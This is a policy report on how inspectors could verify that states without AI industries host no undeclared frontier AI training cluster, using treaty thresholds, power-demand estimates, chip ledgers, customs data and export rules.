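# Verifying that low-capability states host no undeclared frontier AI training cluster

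## What inspectors must rule out, and in which states

In AI governance, absence verification means gathering evidence that a country has no large AI computing site that it should have reported. An international limit on training the most powerful models would depend on it, since many governments would report no such site. Suppose a treaty requires every party to give inspectors a list of its large AI sites, and one government submits an empty list. The inspectors must accept the list or explain why they do not. They have no machines to count, so their confidence has to come from knowing what a hidden site would look like and having searched where one would have been detectable.

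Accelerators are chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. To train a model, developers wire many of them into a cluster and run it for weeks or months to set the model's internal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP. Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines the unit as 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. By its estimate, sixteen H100s working at half their peak rate in faster 8-bit arithmetic would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years.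 At the same pace, 10^25 would take twenty years and 10^26 two centuries.

As far as public reporting shows, no treaty of this kind had entered into force by late November 2026. That month, President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any global regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He and Xi Jinping reached an understanding there that humans should stay involved in military decisions, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* presents as a main result of the trip. A few days earlier, a channel for the United States and China to warn each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In September, 22 political leaders,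 including those of Kenya and Kazakhstan, asked the United Nations to consider a body that could verify compliance with common standards. The United States and China did not sign, as The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* notes.

The duties that inspectors would enforce therefore exist only in draft. Under MIRI's draft, each party would have to register every cluster above a set size within 120 days of entry into force, giving its location and the type and number of its chips. Each party would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. A state with no cluster above that size would have nothing to register.

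### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), bases its account of verification on the distinction between declared and undeclared computing. A verifier checks whether the owner of declared computing ran what it claims to have run, and whether that activity obeyed the rules. The verifier also checks for undeclared computing, which could be extra work on known clusters or work on clusters that nobody reported.

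When a state declares no clusters, inspectors have almost none of this work to do. They have no logs to audit and no spare chip-hours to account for, so their only remaining task is to search for unreported clusters. Baker and colleagues observe that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered. A state that declares nothing can cheat only by hiding a cluster, so the inspectors' conclusion depends entirely on how well they have searched for one.

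An unreported cluster might occupy its own building, or it might sit inside a known data center that supposedly serves banks, a telephone company or a ministry. States with no AI industry often have ordinary data centers, so finding one does not prove a violation. Even a complete list of data centers would not prove compliance, because one of the listed sites could contain the cluster.

Baker and colleagues propose to account for the chips themselves, since electricity has many other uses and algorithms take up almost no physical space. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly prefer tracking chips from the small number of factories that make them to looking for secret buildings, partly because many scattered sites may come to operate as a single cluster. This approach suits a state that makes no accelerators, because every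 chip there must have crossed the border. It works less well for chips that arrived before anyone kept records, which inspectors still have to search for.

The usual catalogue of search methods comes from Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, who list ten and sort them by whose consent they require. Five need little or none from the suspected state:

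- remote sensing, chiefly by satellite
- whistleblowers
- energy monitoring
- analysis of customs data
- financial intelligence

Three more methods are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, which require the state to grant access. The last two, automatic tracking of a chip's location and automatic reporting of forbidden uses, need chip manufacturers to cooperate and rely partly on technology that is still immature.

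A low-capability state has no chip factories or frontier developers to inspect, so the methods that remain from Wasil and colleagues' list are the five remote ones, visits to data centers, and whatever the chips themselves can report. Wasil and colleagues compiled the list from the literature and informal interviews, and they pair each method with a way to evade it, such as burying a site or buying through shell companies. They did not measure how often any method would find a cluster, but they hope that several imperfect methods will cover one another's gaps.

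### Which states, and why they matter

A low-capability state has few or no advanced accelerators and no organization that makes them or develops frontier models. The term has no legal standing. It clearly excludes the United States and China, as well as Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that about 75% of the computing power in their dataset was in the United States and 15% in China, leaving about 10% for all other countries combined. Their data ran to early 2025 and covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's total, so they could well have missed an unpublicized cluster in a small country.

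Scher and colleagues want a halt to cover every country, including those with almost no AI capability, even though they think large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist today. They argue that a halt covering fewer countries would not last, because others would catch up. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and if both countries paused, the next-closest actor might catch up in a couple of years. These rough estimates are for the runner-up, which will already have chips and engineers. A country with neither would enter late, if at all, and would advance slowly without outside help.

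Hosting is the more serious worry, because a state without engineers can still offer land, electricity and secrecy to somebody who brings the chips and the staff. Baker and colleagues list getting every state that hosts large-scale computing to participate as an open problem in verification, since a non-participating host could misuse the machines itself or rent them to a party to the agreement. They suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. Scher and Thiergart make the same point in terms of diplomacy, since fewer host countries means fewer governments whose consent the scheme needs.

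American export policy treats diversion, in which a chip sold to an approved buyer ends up with someone else, as a practical concern. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department cited this risk in November 2026, when it began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. These five countries have data centers, and several are busy trading hubs, but chips diverted from them need not stay there, and a country that nobody inspects is a convenient destination.

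Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. If a third country goes uninspected, each could suspect the other of hiding a cluster there. A credible search of that country can therefore be worth more to the two rivals than the small chance of finding a cluster would suggest, because it removes a reason for either to leave the agreement.

### No frontier cluster above what size?

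The meaning of "frontier" changes over time, and proposals and laws set very different compute thresholds for it. *Taking control* (2023), an early proposal for a moratorium, set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP and argued that the vast majority of AI development needs far less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a scheme by Bilge with two thresholds, one above which only a joint international laboratory may train and a higher one above which nobody may. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already use FLOP thresholds, but both place duties on developers, and neither requires a state to prove that it has no cluster.

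| Size | Where it appears | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Scher and colleagues | The state must register the cluster and open it to monitoring |
| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | The run needs advance approval from inspectors |
| 10^23 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of models that predate the treaty |
| 10^23 FLOP | Bilge, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Only a joint international laboratory may train |
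| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues; *Taking control* | Ban on training |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with testing and reporting duties |
| 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Bilge, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Ban on training |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | Transparency and incident-reporting duties |

California's compute threshold is a hundred times higher than the one above which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. A country that secretly trained a model with that much compute would exceed the draft treaty's limit threefold but still fall below the European threshold.

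Only the first line of the table describes a cluster, which is what inspectors look for. Scher and colleagues set the limit at sixteen chips because that many would take two years to reach the banned amount of training compute, and because very few individuals own that many (the set cost about $500,000 in 2025). Under their definition, a university with two eight-chip H100 servers is at the limit and need not register, but it would have to if it added a third server in the same building. A country with an empty register can therefore still have accelerators, and an inspector who finds a few of them has not found a violation.

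A low threshold makes verification harder. Scher and colleagues judge that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and those of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, expect real difficulty below 100, and concede that a threshold of sixteen will be hard to enforce. These are informed opinions that have not been tested in a trial. Baker and colleagues limit themselves to thousands of high-end chips running for months because, they argue, anything smaller would require more precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary computing. Their definition counts chips spread over many locations as one cluster if a single body controls them, which matters because sites below the registration threshold could pool their work.

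So a search that meets the standard of Baker and colleagues may provide almost no evidence of compliance with MIRI's draft. The clusters that inspectors would have to rule out under the two proposals differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more, and therefore also in their power supply, building and chance of detection.

Any size threshold also becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, inspectors who had cleared a country of clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to look for clusters of about a dozen four years later to give the same assurance. MIRI's draft would restrict research on algorithms to prevent this. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can hold back a fixed level of ability indefinitely, and see verification as a way to gain time to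 prepare defences. A finding of absence can be tested only if it specifies at least a cluster size, a date and a rule for linked sites.

### Computing rented abroad

A country without a cluster can still train a large model. Its companies or ministries can rent accelerators in a foreign data center and use them over the internet. American lawyers call this remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that earlier official guidance left such services outside export control because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

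The November 2026 rule changed that for some customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips are going to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data center can be anywhere in the world. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, Eritrea and Haiti among the countries covered, though the main target is China. One H100 provides 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s.

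On the assumptions behind MIRI's two-year figure, 758 H100s would take roughly fifteen days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit. A customer could therefore exceed that limit while staying below the American threshold. The American rule serves a different purpose, and it does not cover many low-capability states.

Inspectors who searched the customer's territory would correctly report that it held no cluster. Only monitoring of the host's clusters could reveal the training run, and that monitoring may not exist if the host has not joined the agreement.

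## How big the cluster would be and which power systems could carry it

Inspectors can estimate how much electricity a cluster on a state's own territory would need without visiting the country. They start from the training run that the agreement forbids, work out how many chips would be needed to finish it in a given time, and compare the power those chips would draw with the country's electricity consumption. This is the easiest check available because it uses public statistics and needs nobody's consent. It can nearly settle whether a very small economy is hosting a very large run, but it can't determine whether any country is hosting a small one.

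### From operations to chips

The number of chips comes from one division:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for one another. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, so at 40% utilisation it completes about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP therefore needs about 290 H100s, and one of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000.

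The 40% is an assumption, and MIRI's draft treaty assumes 50%. At 30% the cluster would need a third more chips, and at 50% a fifth fewer. Breakdowns lower the figure. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). A secret cluster with fewer spare parts and less experienced staff would probably lose more time than Meta did.

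A team that can train with 8-bit numbers needs half as many chips, because this format doubles the H100's peak speed to 1,979 trillion operations a second. Most frontier training runs probably now use it, according to *Methodology*, which documents the public catalogue of AI data centers kept by the research institute Epoch AI.

A longer run reduces the number of chips needed even further. In 16-bit arithmetic, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s over 100 days but only 8,000 over a full year. Companies finish in months because a competitor would otherwise overtake them, but a state that cheats on a worldwide halt has fewer competitors to fear. Inspectors must therefore decide how long a run they need to guard against, as well as how large.

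### From chips to megawatts and dollars

An H100 draws about 700 watts. Servers, networking and cooling bring the total to at least twice that, and estimates of the total agree fairly well. Teague and colleagues put 100,000 H100s at about 70 MW for the chips alone and 150 MW with servers and network, or 1.5 kW per chip before cooling. Epoch AI's standard allowances, which come partly from a newer Nvidia server, give 1.5 to 1.7 kW with cooling included. Adding the same cooling allowances to Teague and colleagues' figure gives 1.8 to 2.1 kW. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts processors at about 40% of an AI data center's power, which implies 1.75 kW per H100, near the middle of the overall range.

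This figure is the capacity a site must have, and actual use is lower. Epoch AI finds that data centers typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. A training run keeps its chips busy, so 80% of capacity, or 1.4 kW per chip, is a reasonable estimate of its steady load.

| Training run over 100 days | H100s | Site capacity | Average load | Cost of chips | Cost of whole site |
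|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.5 MW | 0.4 MW | $9 million | $15 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 5 MW | 4 MW | $90 million | $150 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 50 MW | 40 MW | $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 146,000 | 260 MW | 200 MW | $4.6 billion | $7.7 billion |

The chip costs assume about $31,000 for each H100, the 2025 price behind MIRI's estimate for a sixteen-chip cluster. Smuggled chips would presumably cost more than the list price. The site costs use Epoch AI's figure of roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, with about two-thirds of that money going to computing equipment. Epoch AI derived this figure for very large data centers, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a few racks in an existing building.

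Cost alone rules out few states, because a foreign sponsor could pay the several billion dollars that many poor governments could not afford. The sponsor would find it harder to supply a power system.

### The largest sites of 2026

The bottom row of the table describes a cluster that would have been the world's most powerful not long ago. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

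According to Epoch AI, by late November 2026 Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, had the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, and its computing equipment drew 946 MW. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, drew slightly more, at 1,037 MW, but had the computing power of only 818,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 could complete 10^24 FLOP in about forty minutes, 10^26 in under three days and 5 × 10^26 in two weeks. The size of even such a conspicuous site is uncertain, since Epoch AI's trends page lists Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a third more than its catalogue does.

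The power a "frontier" cluster needs therefore depends heavily on the definition. Matching the leading American sites would take about a gigawatt, which most national grids could not spare, while a cluster that broke the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty would need less than half a megawatt. The power needed to match the leading sites is also rising. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

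### Comparing the load with national demand

Dividing a country's annual electricity consumption by the 8,760 hours in a year gives its average demand. Ember's *Yearly Electricity Data*, a free dataset from an energy think tank, covers more than 200 countries and territories. A steady load of 200 MW uses 1.75 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Such a load is more than a tenth of average demand in a country that consumes less than 17.5 TWh a year, and more than half in one that consumes less than 3.5 TWh.

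| Average load | Training run (H100s, 100 days) | UN members where it exceeds 10% of average demand | UN members where it exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 100 | 50 |
| 40 MW | 10^26 FLOP | 50 | 28 |
| 4 MW | 10^25 FLOP | 15 | 3 |
| 0.4 MW | 10^24 FLOP | 0 | 0 |

These counts cover the 185 members with a consumption figure. The other eight are microstates such as Monaco and Tuvalu, which would almost certainly join the group above 50% for the largest cluster.

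Haiti's average demand is about 98 MW, Eritrea's about 51 MW and the Central African Republic's about 16 MW. In 39 states, including these, a 200 MW cluster would use more electricity than the whole country does now. In Kenya, which is near the other end of the list, the same cluster would add 11% to demand.

The two cut-offs are judgements about how much slack a grid has. An operator might find a tenth by running reserve plants harder or cutting off other customers. Finding half would normally require new power stations and lines, which take years to build and leave plenty of evidence.

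Electricity statistics for the smallest countries are often old. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026) had 2025 data for only 91 of the 215 countries it analysed, and the latest figure for the Central African Republic is from 2023. Errors from old data rarely change the conclusion about whether a country's power system could carry a large cluster. If the Central African Republic used three times as much electricity as reported, a 200 MW load would still be about four times its average demand.

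### Where the comparison misleads

On a large grid, the cluster would add too little demand to notice in an annual total, about 0.7% of average demand in Egypt and 0.9% in Pakistan. The DayOne site at Nusajaya, Malaysia, is the fifth-largest AI data center in the world by power in Epoch AI's catalogue. Its computing equipment draws 473 MW, or only about 2% of Malaysia's average demand. Inspectors who had only the national total would have no reason to suspect that the site was there.

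Countries with surplus hydropower can pass the test and still have enough electricity for a cluster. Laos uses 15.6 TWh a year, so a 200 MW cluster would exceed a tenth of its demand. But Laos generates 52.3 TWh, mostly from dams, and exports the difference, which averages 4.2 GW and would supply about twenty such clusters. Paraguay's surplus would supply nine. Diverting exports to a cluster would reduce what neighbouring countries receive, but a drought or a change of contract could also explain the shortfall. For exporters, inspectors should therefore compare the cluster's demand with total generation and with what the neighbours receive, as well as with domestic demand.

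In a gas-producing state, average electricity demand can understate how large a cluster the country could power. Equatorial Guinea's average demand is about 170 MW, less than the largest cluster would draw, but that figure reflects the small number of customers more than the supply of energy. The country exports natural gas, and a site with its own turbines could burn some of it without connecting to the public grid.

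Imports can let a country power a larger cluster than its own generation suggests. Luxembourg generates less than a quarter of the electricity it uses and imports the rest from its neighbours. A 200 MW load would be about 26% of its average demand, but the relevant limit is the capacity of its cross-border lines. A government might also shut a smelter and give its electricity to the cluster, leaving national consumption unchanged.

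The comparison still works if the cluster is split among several sites in one country. A site of 5,000 chips, Scher and Thiergart's example size, would draw only about 7 MW, but thirty of them would still draw the same 200 MW or so from the national system. If the sites were spread over thirty countries, the load would be too small to stand out in most of them.

### Shrinking footprints

The figures so far are for H100s and today's methods, but newer chips do more computing per watt. The historical gain is 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, the same run would need about 36% of the electricity after three years, and the 200 MW load would fall to about 75 MW. The computing power that a dollar buys also rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025 (90% confidence interval 36–66%), according to Epoch AI's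 *Chip performance per dollar*. At that rate, the chips for the largest run in the table would cost about $1.4 billion after three years, down from $4.6 billion.

Part of this shrinkage has already happened. In late 2026 Colossus 2 supplied its computing equipment with about 0.85 kW for each H100-equivalent, compared with the roughly 1.2 kW that Epoch AI allows for an actual H100. With equipment like that and 8-bit arithmetic, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days would average about 65 MW. The number of states where this load exceeded half of average electricity demand would drop from 50 to the low thirties.

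A low-capability state might not get such chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which governments track chip production so that only monitored data centers receive new accelerators. If that worked, a hidden cluster would have to use chips diverted earlier, and its power demand would stay close to the older figures.

Better training methods matter more, but estimates of their effect vary widely. MIRI's draft cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds gains of about 1.6 times a year when training data and model size stay fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two and fifty. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up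 Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which averages the trends at different ability levels using subjective weights.

Applied for three years to a run that starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the rates give very different clusters:

| Yearly fall in compute needed for the same ability | Compute after three years | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Average load with chips three years newer |
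|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 146,000 | 75 MW |
| 1.6 times | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 36,000 | 18 MW |
| 3 times | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 5,400 | 2.8 MW |
| 10 times | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 146 | 0.07 MW |
| 60 times | 2 × 10^21 FLOP | Fewer than 1 | Less than 1 kW |

The last row is hard to believe, since it implies that anyone with one good chip could train a model that once needed a 200 MW site. Barnett treats that outcome as the point at which governance through computing power would probably become infeasible. The row extends a short trend for which the evidence is thin. One common way to estimate the trend is to draw a line through models that reach the same ability with less and less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) allows as few as three models per line. The study also estimates the yearly gain in ability at fixed compute, and those estimates differ by a factor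 of sixteen.

A small cluster may also benefit at less than the full rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as runs grow: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. In one example from the study, reproduced by Epoch AI, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, part of the measured progress came from building bigger clusters, and someone confined to a small one would miss it. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the study extrapolates from there to 10^23.

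Even a state with few engineers could use better training data to reduce the compute it needs. It could train its model on the output of a stronger published model, a technique called distillation, without inventing anything. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's ability for about 3% of its training compute. Inspectors would therefore be safer assuming that the compute needed for a given capability falls at least threefold each year, near the cautious end of the estimates, than assuming it doesn't fall.

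Whether the screen weakens also depends on how the agreement defines the forbidden cluster. If the limit is a fixed number of operations, the power load shrinks only as chips improve. If the limit is a level of ability, the load shrinks faster, because the compute needed to reach that level is also falling steeply. If "frontier" means whatever the leading developers are running, the load rises. Epoch AI reports that, as of 2025, the power needed for frontier training had been doubling every year.

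### Which states this step can clear

Inspectors can rule out a cluster at this step if its load would exceed half of the state's average electricity demand and the state has no large electricity surplus, no fuel of its own to burn on site and no strong connection to a neighbour's grid. This finding holds only for the run length and chip generation used to estimate the load. It also assumes that nobody is importing fuel for a private power station, which would require enough fuel to attract attention.

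Haiti, Madagascar, Eritrea, Cape Verde and most small island states can reasonably be cleared of hosting the 200 MW cluster. If the sponsor has the newest chips and trains in 8-bit arithmetic, Madagascar can no longer be cleared, because the cluster would need only 65 MW, about a quarter of the country's average demand. Eritrea and Cape Verde can still be cleared of the 40 MW cluster, but Haiti cannot, since 40 MW is about 41% of its average demand and a determined government might find that much by cutting off other users. Only Tonga, Nauru and Kiribati can be cleared of the 4 MW cluster. This method cannot clear Laos, Paraguay, Equatorial Guinea, Egypt or Pakistan of any cluster in the table.

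Power capacity cannot rule out a 10^24 run in any state. Such a run draws 0.4 MW, roughly what 400 American homes use, and even Kiribati's average demand is about ten times higher. The sixteen-chip registration threshold in MIRI's draft corresponds to about 28 kW of capacity, which a single diesel generator could supply. A state cleared of training could also still run a finished model. Barnett notes that a model which takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can then run on a handful. At these sizes, inspectors cannot tell from electricity whether a state is complying and have to trace the chips themselves.

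## Counting accelerators through import records and supplier reports

A state that makes no accelerators has to import them, and few companies can supply them. Nvidia, AMD, Google and a handful of other firms design nearly all the advanced accelerators sold outside China. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most of them, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-speed memory, and TSMC and a few contractors package the memory and processor together. A country starting from nothing would need a plant costing tens of billions of dollars and, for the newest designs, lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors can therefore assume that a low-capability state is not making its own accelerators and will not be for years.

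The companies and customs offices along this short supply chain usually recorded what passed through, so most of the necessary records already exist. Inspectors could combine them into an accelerator ledger, a running account of the accelerators that entered a country, left it or went out of use. If the ledger and the state's declaration disagree, inspectors can ask the government about the specific discrepancy. No government has announced such a ledger for a whole country.

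### How the ledger works

Scher and Thiergart propose to locate chips at one moment, through self-reporting and inspection or by monitoring the factories, and to keep them under observation from then on. In bookkeeping terms, inspectors need an opening stock and a record of every later change:

expected stock = opening stock + arrivals − re-exports − retirements

unexplained remainder = expected stock − chips located in the country

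Inspectors start counting arrivals from the manufacturers' sales records. Each accelerator has a serial number, so Nvidia can tell which server builder received it, and the server builder can tell which machine it went into and who bought that machine. The buyer is often a distributor, and inspectors then have to follow resellers' invoices to the company that installed the server. If the exporter needed a licence, inspectors can compare the invoices with the buyer and purpose given in the application. Customs records from the exporting and importing countries help confirm that a crate of about the right weight and value moved between them.

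A sales list alone is a poor guide to where chips are. In Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, but shipments to Singapore were less than 2%. Companies ran their invoices through Singapore and had the goods delivered elsewhere. An inspector therefore needs the delivery address and proof that the chips stayed there.

Inspectors should demand stronger proof to remove chips from a country's count than to add them, because a state hiding chips benefits when the count is too low. They should subtract re-exported chips only when the receiving country confirms their arrival, so that the chips move to that country's count instead of disappearing from both. They should subtract retired chips only when someone has watched their destruction. Commercial data centers replace accelerators after several years, but the old ones still work,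 and a government with no other supply would keep using them.

The ledger's totals are in H100-equivalents, based on peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.3 and its newer B200 as about 2.3.

### What customs records can show

Customs offices classify goods under the Harmonized System, a list of six-digit codes that nearly all trading countries share. It has no code for AI accelerators. Depending on how the exporter packs them, they usually fall under one of four headings:

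| Code | Category | AI goods | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Assembled AI servers | Ordinary servers, desktop computers without screens |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some accelerator cards | Adapter and control cards |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts | Accelerator boards | Memory modules, motherboards, gaming graphics cards |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Unmounted chips | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |

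Many countries add their own digits to the shared six-digit codes, but these additions differ, so imports can be compared between two countries only by the first six digits. An annual total under any of these six-digit codes therefore mixes AI hardware with office equipment.

Price helps to distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones in import records. The indictment in a California criminal case cites an order for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). That is $281,000 a server, while an ordinary one costs perhaps $10,000. Such a machine weighs about 130 kg, so its value exceeds $2,000 a kilogram, several times that of ordinary servers. Inspectors with access to individual customs entries could pick out shipments in that range. An importer can evade this check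 by declaring a false value or by describing servers as used parts.

Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge in imports that known sites don't account for. This works best in a small economy. A cluster able to complete 10^24 FLOP in 100 days would need about 37 eight-chip servers, worth $10 million at the price in the California case. If a country normally imports $200,000 worth of servers a month, that purchase would equal more than four years of server imports. The same purchase would go unnoticed in Malaysia, where data centers buy accelerators by the thousand.

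Inspectors can also compare what exporting countries report sending with what the importing country reports receiving, a method that economists call mirror statistics. This is useful against a dishonest government because that government controls only one of the two figures. But the figures rarely match even when everyone is honest. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, and statisticians often allow about 6% for the difference.

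Transit trade creates larger gaps. If a Taiwanese firm sends servers to a distributor in Singapore, who sells them on to Laos, Taiwan may record an export to Singapore while Laos records an import from Taiwan. Some governments also leave goods in free zones out of their import statistics. In these zones, a company can land, store and sometimes use goods without formally bringing them into the country's customs territory. A data center can stand inside one, so its servers may be missing from the import figures. Many poor countries publish detailed trade figures a year or more late, by which time a 100-day training run would be over.

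### A worked example

Suppose a fictional country, Norvia, bought its first A100s in 2021 and now declares that it has no unreported cluster. Its trading partners recorded $60 million of server exports to Norvia over the whole period. With 6% added for freight, Norvia's recorded imports should have been about $63.6 million, but they were $47 million. Deliveries to a free zone account for $10 million of the $16.6 million gap, and goods still at sea when the period closed account for $4.3 million. The remaining $2.3 million would buy about 65 H100s in servers at the California price, or more than 200 ordinary servers.

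The inspectors then turn to serial numbers:

| Entry | Evidence | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sales by makers and server builders | Delivery addresses | 320 A100, 480 H100, 40 B200 | +668 |
| Sales by foreign resellers | Invoices | 96 H100 | +96 |
| Re-exports | Receiving country's customs entries | 160 H100 | −160 |
| Retirements | Witnessed destruction | 80 A100 | −24 |
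| Expected stock | Sum of the lines above | 240 A100, 416 H100, 40 B200 | 580 |
| Chips at declared sites | Inspectors' count | 200 A100, 288 H100, 40 B200 | −440 |
| Gap before enquiries | Difference | 40 A100, 128 H100 | 140 |
| Faulty chips returned to the maker | Maker's warranty records | 24 H100 | −24 |
| Unsold stock | Visit to a distributor's warehouse | 40 H100 | −40 |
| Unexplained remainder | Difference | 40 A100, 64 H100 | 76 |

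The 64 missing H100s would fill eight servers, and their cost roughly matches the gap in the trade figures. This suggests that one shipment left the exporting country and Norvia's customs office never logged it. The servers may be running in a government basement, or they may just as well have been diverted to another country on the way. In that case Norvia's declaration is true, and the error is in the other country's records.

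How much the remainder of 76 H100-equivalents matters depends on the agreement. At 40% utilisation, these chips would need nearly thirteen months to reach 10^24 FLOP. The remainder is almost five times the sixteen-chip registration limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so inspectors enforcing that draft could not end their inquiry. The standard of Baker and colleagues concerns thousands of chips, and under it the remainder would be too small to pursue.

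The remainder in this example counts only missing chips that were recorded on the way in, so even careful bookkeeping would not reveal unrecorded ones. If a smuggler bought servers in a third country under a false name and brought them in without a record, they would appear in neither the sales lists nor the trade figures for Norvia, and the remainder could be zero even with a cluster in the country. Inspectors can judge that risk only from how many chips are diverted from the supply chain elsewhere.

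### What export rules oblige suppliers to report

American rules matter most for the ledger because they also apply abroad. The United States claims authority over accelerators that foreign factories make with American technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that its November 2026 rule kept this worldwide reach. A seller who sends an advanced Nvidia chip from Taiwan to Laos needs a US licence even if the chip never enters the United States.

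The rule does not treat all countries alike. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out which groups of destinations need a licence and how officials will decide. Placing some of the states from the earlier power comparison in these groups shows how uneven the resulting record would be:

| Destination | Licence for advanced accelerators | What a ledger could draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti, Eritrea and other arms-embargoed states | Required, normally refused | Applications and refusals |
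| Laos, Egypt, Pakistan | Required, normally granted | Licences that name the buyer and purpose |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Required, except for firms with a US headquarters or parent | Licences, and exporters' monthly reports on the exempt firms |
| Kenya, Paraguay, Madagascar | Not normally required | Exporters' own files |

Electricity figures cannot rule out an undeclared cluster in Paraguay, and American licensing officers have no routine record of the chips it buys. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have extended licensing to the whole world. The next administration never enforced it, and the November rule formally rescinded it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the replacement as a set of more targeted controls. These suit a policy aimed at China but leave inspectors of small states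 with fewer records to check.

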